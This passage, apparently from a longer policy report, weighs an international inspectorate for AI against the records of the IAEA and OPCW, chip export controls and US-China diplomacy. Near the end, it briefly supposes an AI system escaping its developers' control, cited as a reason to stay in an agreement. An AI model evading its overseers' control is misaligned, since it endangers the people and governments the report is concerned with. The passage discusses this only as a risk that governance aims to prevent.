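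Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify three ways in which AI differs from the subjects of earlier treaties, one of which is dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show a violation, but a cluster of AI chips could be used to train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous. The contrast is weaker for phosgene and other chemicals with industrial uses.

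Another difference is pay. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An AI agency would have to recruit people who could earn several times as much at the companies it inspects. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years of service.

The third difference is how fast the technology changes. The OPCW still largely uses procedures from 1997, because chemical weapons have changed little. AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so an agency would need to keep rewriting its inspection rules.

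The historical data give only limited support for this design. Another study of the same database, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues' *Who Watches?*, counted 99 mechanisms, of which 61 were bilateral and 38 multilateral. Only about a fifth used international bodies, so the ratio for remote monitoring rests on about 20 mechanisms, some from the same treaties. International bodies also handled different subjects from the bilateral treaties, which could explain why they used more cameras and sensors. And counting the methods that treaties adopted does not show which ones caught violators. From the data, *Who Watches?* instead recommends that governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements in the near term, and that an international inspectorate come later.

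### Why a fixed training limit gets weaker

Even if inspectors solved all these problems and could measure every training run on a declared site, a limit on computation would become less effective as algorithms improved.

Take a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. At 16-bit precision and half their maximum speed, the chips perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need about four years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. (With the 8-bit arithmetic assumed earlier, they would need two.)

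Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 3^4, or 81:

10^24 ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The same 16 chips could do that computation in about 18 days. The number in the treaty would not have changed, but a cluster too small to need monitoring could produce a model that once required the largest legal training run. A few months later, training the model would take less than 10^22 FLOP, so it would not need approval even at a declared site.

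#### How fast do algorithms improve?

Threefold a year may be too low, though estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) puts the rate at about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

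| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate from | Time until a model that needed 10^24 FLOP needs only 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | *International AI Safety Report 2026* (low end) | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI | 1.1 years |

These rates come from a period when developers were also using far more computation every year, and they might not continue under a ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that many of the measured gains came from this growth, because some inventions save more computation in larger training runs. In their experiments, the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If they are right, a limit on training would also slow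 the progress that undermines it. But Ho notes that they ran only small experiments and extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks that better training data explain much of the improvement, and developers could keep improving their data under a limit.

#### Lowering the limit or restricting research

An agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel do this whenever tests show that a model has matched earlier ones with less computation. But each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller clusters, which is the task they are worst at. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

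Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to stop this trend and prevent sudden advances. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

Research is harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could look for new algorithms on monitored chips, and how software could scan requests to AI models for signs of banned research. Companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding banned research would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder. Neither method would reveal research on unmonitored chips.

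Interviews could fill some of the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But he warns that tracking people would achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Programming shows early signs of this. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

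#### Models that improve after training

A training limit also misses abilities that a model gains from inference, the computation it uses when it runs. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so two models with the same training can differ greatly in what they can do. Training computation is already an imperfect guide to progress. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

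Monitoring inference would be a much larger job than monitoring training. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model could do AI research well enough to help build a dangerous successor, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it. He therefore argues that governments should prevent such models from being trained. A leading open model's files take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors who discovered an illegal training run after it had finished might be able to prove that it took place, but they could not confirm that the model was gone.

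## What would happen to a violator, and would the great powers agree?

When the IAEA or the OPCW reports a breach, governments decide how to respond. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) studied how governments responded to actual or alleged violations by Iran, Syria and Russia to see what an AI agency could expect. All three cases have changed a good deal since then.

### Iran

Iran began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s, and the IAEA did not find it. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Board of Governors formally found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure.

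The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal with six powers. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 because, the Trump administration argued, the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles. Inspections were working at the time, and IAEA reports confirmed that Iran at first kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them as the United States tightened sanctions.

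The 2015 deal also contained a way around the Security Council veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. The sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

By then Israel and the United States had used force. On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in breach, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Attackers hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28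 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, that is about ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to check the stockpile for seventeen months.

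As of November 2026, the IAEA's only recent inspections in Iran had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented access. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

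The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Iran's case suggests that such strikes could destroy the buildings but also end inspections. A trained model would be easier to save than uranium because its developer could keep a copy elsewhere.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The OPCW supervised the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators first blamed the Syrian air force for specific attacks in April 2020. A year later, the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

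Tougher penalties required the approval of the Security Council, where Russia protected Assad. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and another Russian veto that November ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who had carried out the attacks.

Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found there. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July and that no other member had ever lost theirs. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

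### Russia

In May 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and imposed sanctions. Wasil links this to Russia's loss of its seat at the OPCW. But Russia is still a member, and it lost only its place on the Executive Council, in November 2023, before the American finding. In November 2026 it failed to win a place for the fourth year running, with 46 votes, according to a Ukrainian report, UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

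The accusations remain unresolved. In November 2024 OPCW experts confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of using munitions filled with chloropicrin, a choking agent, in January and April 2026, according to a Russian state media report, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026). A challenge inspection could have tested the earlier claims, but nobody requested one.

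### Failures to detect and failures to act

Inspectors failed to find Iran's secret programme before 2002 and Syria's hidden bombs. OPCW staff had reported for years that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they could not find the weapons while Assad controlled access. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, did worse. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed it. Better monitoring of chips, or better protection for whistleblowers, would help an AI agency detect hidden violations.

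Neither would have changed the outcome once investigators had blamed Assad's air force, because a permanent member of the Security Council blocked the response. In Ukraine, governments did not even agree to a full investigation. Wasil concludes that international inspectors supply valuable evidence but cannot replace the political will of the major powers.

Penalties can help. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its programme for several years. But Iran was a middle-sized state facing six stronger ones that, for a time, all wanted to limit that programme.

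### Why the strongest states are harder to bind

The NPT let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them a reason to enforce the treaty against everyone else. An AI agreement could not exempt the leading AI powers in the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity and China about 15 per cent. If both were exempt, the agency would inspect about a tenth of that capacity. Both countries can also veto Security Council sanctions against themselves.

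Great powers have accepted limits on their own weapons before. The United States and Russia destroyed their declared chemical stockpiles. Under the 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet inspectors could permanently monitor certain missile plants and check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Each country kept to the limits because the other might otherwise abandon them, not because an outside body forced it to.

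That arrangement is a better precedent for the United States and China than anything the IAEA does, but it is fragile. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the successor treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement could end the same way, over a war or trade dispute unrelated to AI.

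The parties to START also agreed on the danger. Wasil points out that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before the IAEA existed, while experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that doubts the danger has less reason to give up an advantage.

### Would access to chips persuade them?

Belfield proposes an incentive called the Secure Chips Agreement, an "NPT for AI" to go with his International AI Agency. It copies Article III of the NPT, which bars exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country that broke the rules would lose access to these sales until it complied again.

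The agreement would develop from existing US export controls in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity number and an entry in a registry.
2. Owners document every transfer, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
4. Exporters make sales depend on compliance with the agency's safeguards.

Belfield argues that a few countries could run this system, because the main suppliers are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Buyers could not escape it for long by stockpiling, since new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Suppliers would also want to stop any country from becoming a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven for unsafe AI.

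The threat of losing chip supplies would work best on countries that buy many chips but make no advanced ones, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would put little pressure on the United States, which designs the leading chips and organises the export controls. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold their products from the United States, but both depend on it for security.

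Exporters have less left to threaten China with, because US controls have restricted its access to the best chips since October 2022. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least let China regain access by complying. That offer matters less if China can do without legal access. Gomes notes that, despite the controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it said rivalled the leading systems. Smugglers also get around the controls, and one network that US authorities broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

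In August 2025 Washington also let Nvidia and AMD sell certain less powerful AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. If China can simply buy chips, it has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for them. The Secure Chips Agreement therefore could not create a US-China bargain, though it could help to spread one to other countries.

### Could an agency be ready in time?

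Even willing governments might move too slowly. As *International AI Institutions* recounts, critics point to the IAEA's own history:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1957 | States found the IAEA |
| 1961 | The IAEA adopts its first safeguards document |
| 1968 | States conclude the NPT, which gives the IAEA a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons |
| 1997 | The Additional Protocol strengthens its power to look for undeclared activity |

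France and China both tested their first nuclear weapons between the IAEA's founding in 1957 and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. AI leaves less room for delay. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given AI ability could fall 81-fold in four years, which is how long the IAEA took to write its first safeguards document.

Belfield proposes building the system in stages. National regulators, safety institutes and export controls already exist, and each could be useful before an international agency had full powers. Governments can also start from existing treaties that took decades to write. An agency need not begin weak. The OPCW could conduct challenge inspections from its first day in 1997, although diplomats had spent many years negotiating that power.

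Building the agreement in stages saves time only if the early steps restrain someone. An early chip registry would help, because inspectors could not easily reconstruct the records later. Regular meetings would not slow a training run. Wasil adds that an agreement could succeed even if it later collapsed, as long as it first gave researchers 10 or 30 years to learn how to control advanced AI.

### Who would control the agency?

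Some critics would oppose a powerful AI agency even if governments could create one. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues that central control over the most capable models would favour the companies that already lead and any criminals willing to steal the models. Everyone else would lose access, and with it some of their ability to check those in power. Hardware controls that enforce a training limit could also let a government shut down a political opponent's computers.

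An AI agency could also give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure while a few powerful members decided what counted as a violation. Arms control history gives some support to this worry. Participants in a 2026 hackathon on AI safety coded 128 agreements from the Uppsala University database for inspection authority, the burden of compliance, and the ability to challenge a finding. Agreements with more inspection authority also tended to impose heavier burdens, but they did not tend to give states correspondingly more power to challenge findings. Multilateral treaties gave states more room for consultation than bilateral ones but weaker inspection powers.

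The analysis counts provisions in treaty texts, so it cannot show how often inspectors treated a country unfairly. But unfairness can harm a treaty's members and also weaken the treaty itself. India rejected the NPT as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons outside it. The participants reply that leaving an AI agreement would bring less security than India gained, because a system that escaped its developers' control would also endanger the country that built it. That argument will persuade only governments that take loss of control seriously.

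Gomes proposes several safeguards against abuse of chip controls:

- Several parties must sign any order to restrict or disable chips, much as more than one person must authorise the use of some nuclear weapons.
- Tamper-evident logs record every action for independent auditors.
- The rules expire unless members renew them.
- Civil society groups have formal seats, with access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions.

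Penalties would rise in steps, from closer monitoring to the loss of certification and then referral to a multilateral body. These measures would make it hard for one government to misuse the system alone, but would do less to stop two governments acting together. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, so a requirement for several signatures would protect other countries only if some of the signatures had to come from them. An expiry date would also let a single reluctant power end the limits by refusing to renew them.

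### Where governments stood in late 2026

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not support global control of AI. He said in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He argued that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to understand what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria and wanted to work with leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. The published remarks do not discuss chip inspections or a training limit.

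Other leaders asked for more at the UN General Assembly in September, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

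Trump has nevertheless negotiated with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",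 according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

None of these announcements gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centres. In a dialogue, each side shares only what it chooses to, and an incident channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Grossi said in 2026 that a possible US-Iran nuclear deal would be "an illusion of an agreement" without verification, according to The Jerusalem Post.

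Companies' voluntary commitments are weaker still, because a company can change them. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued (Sofi, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, 2026).
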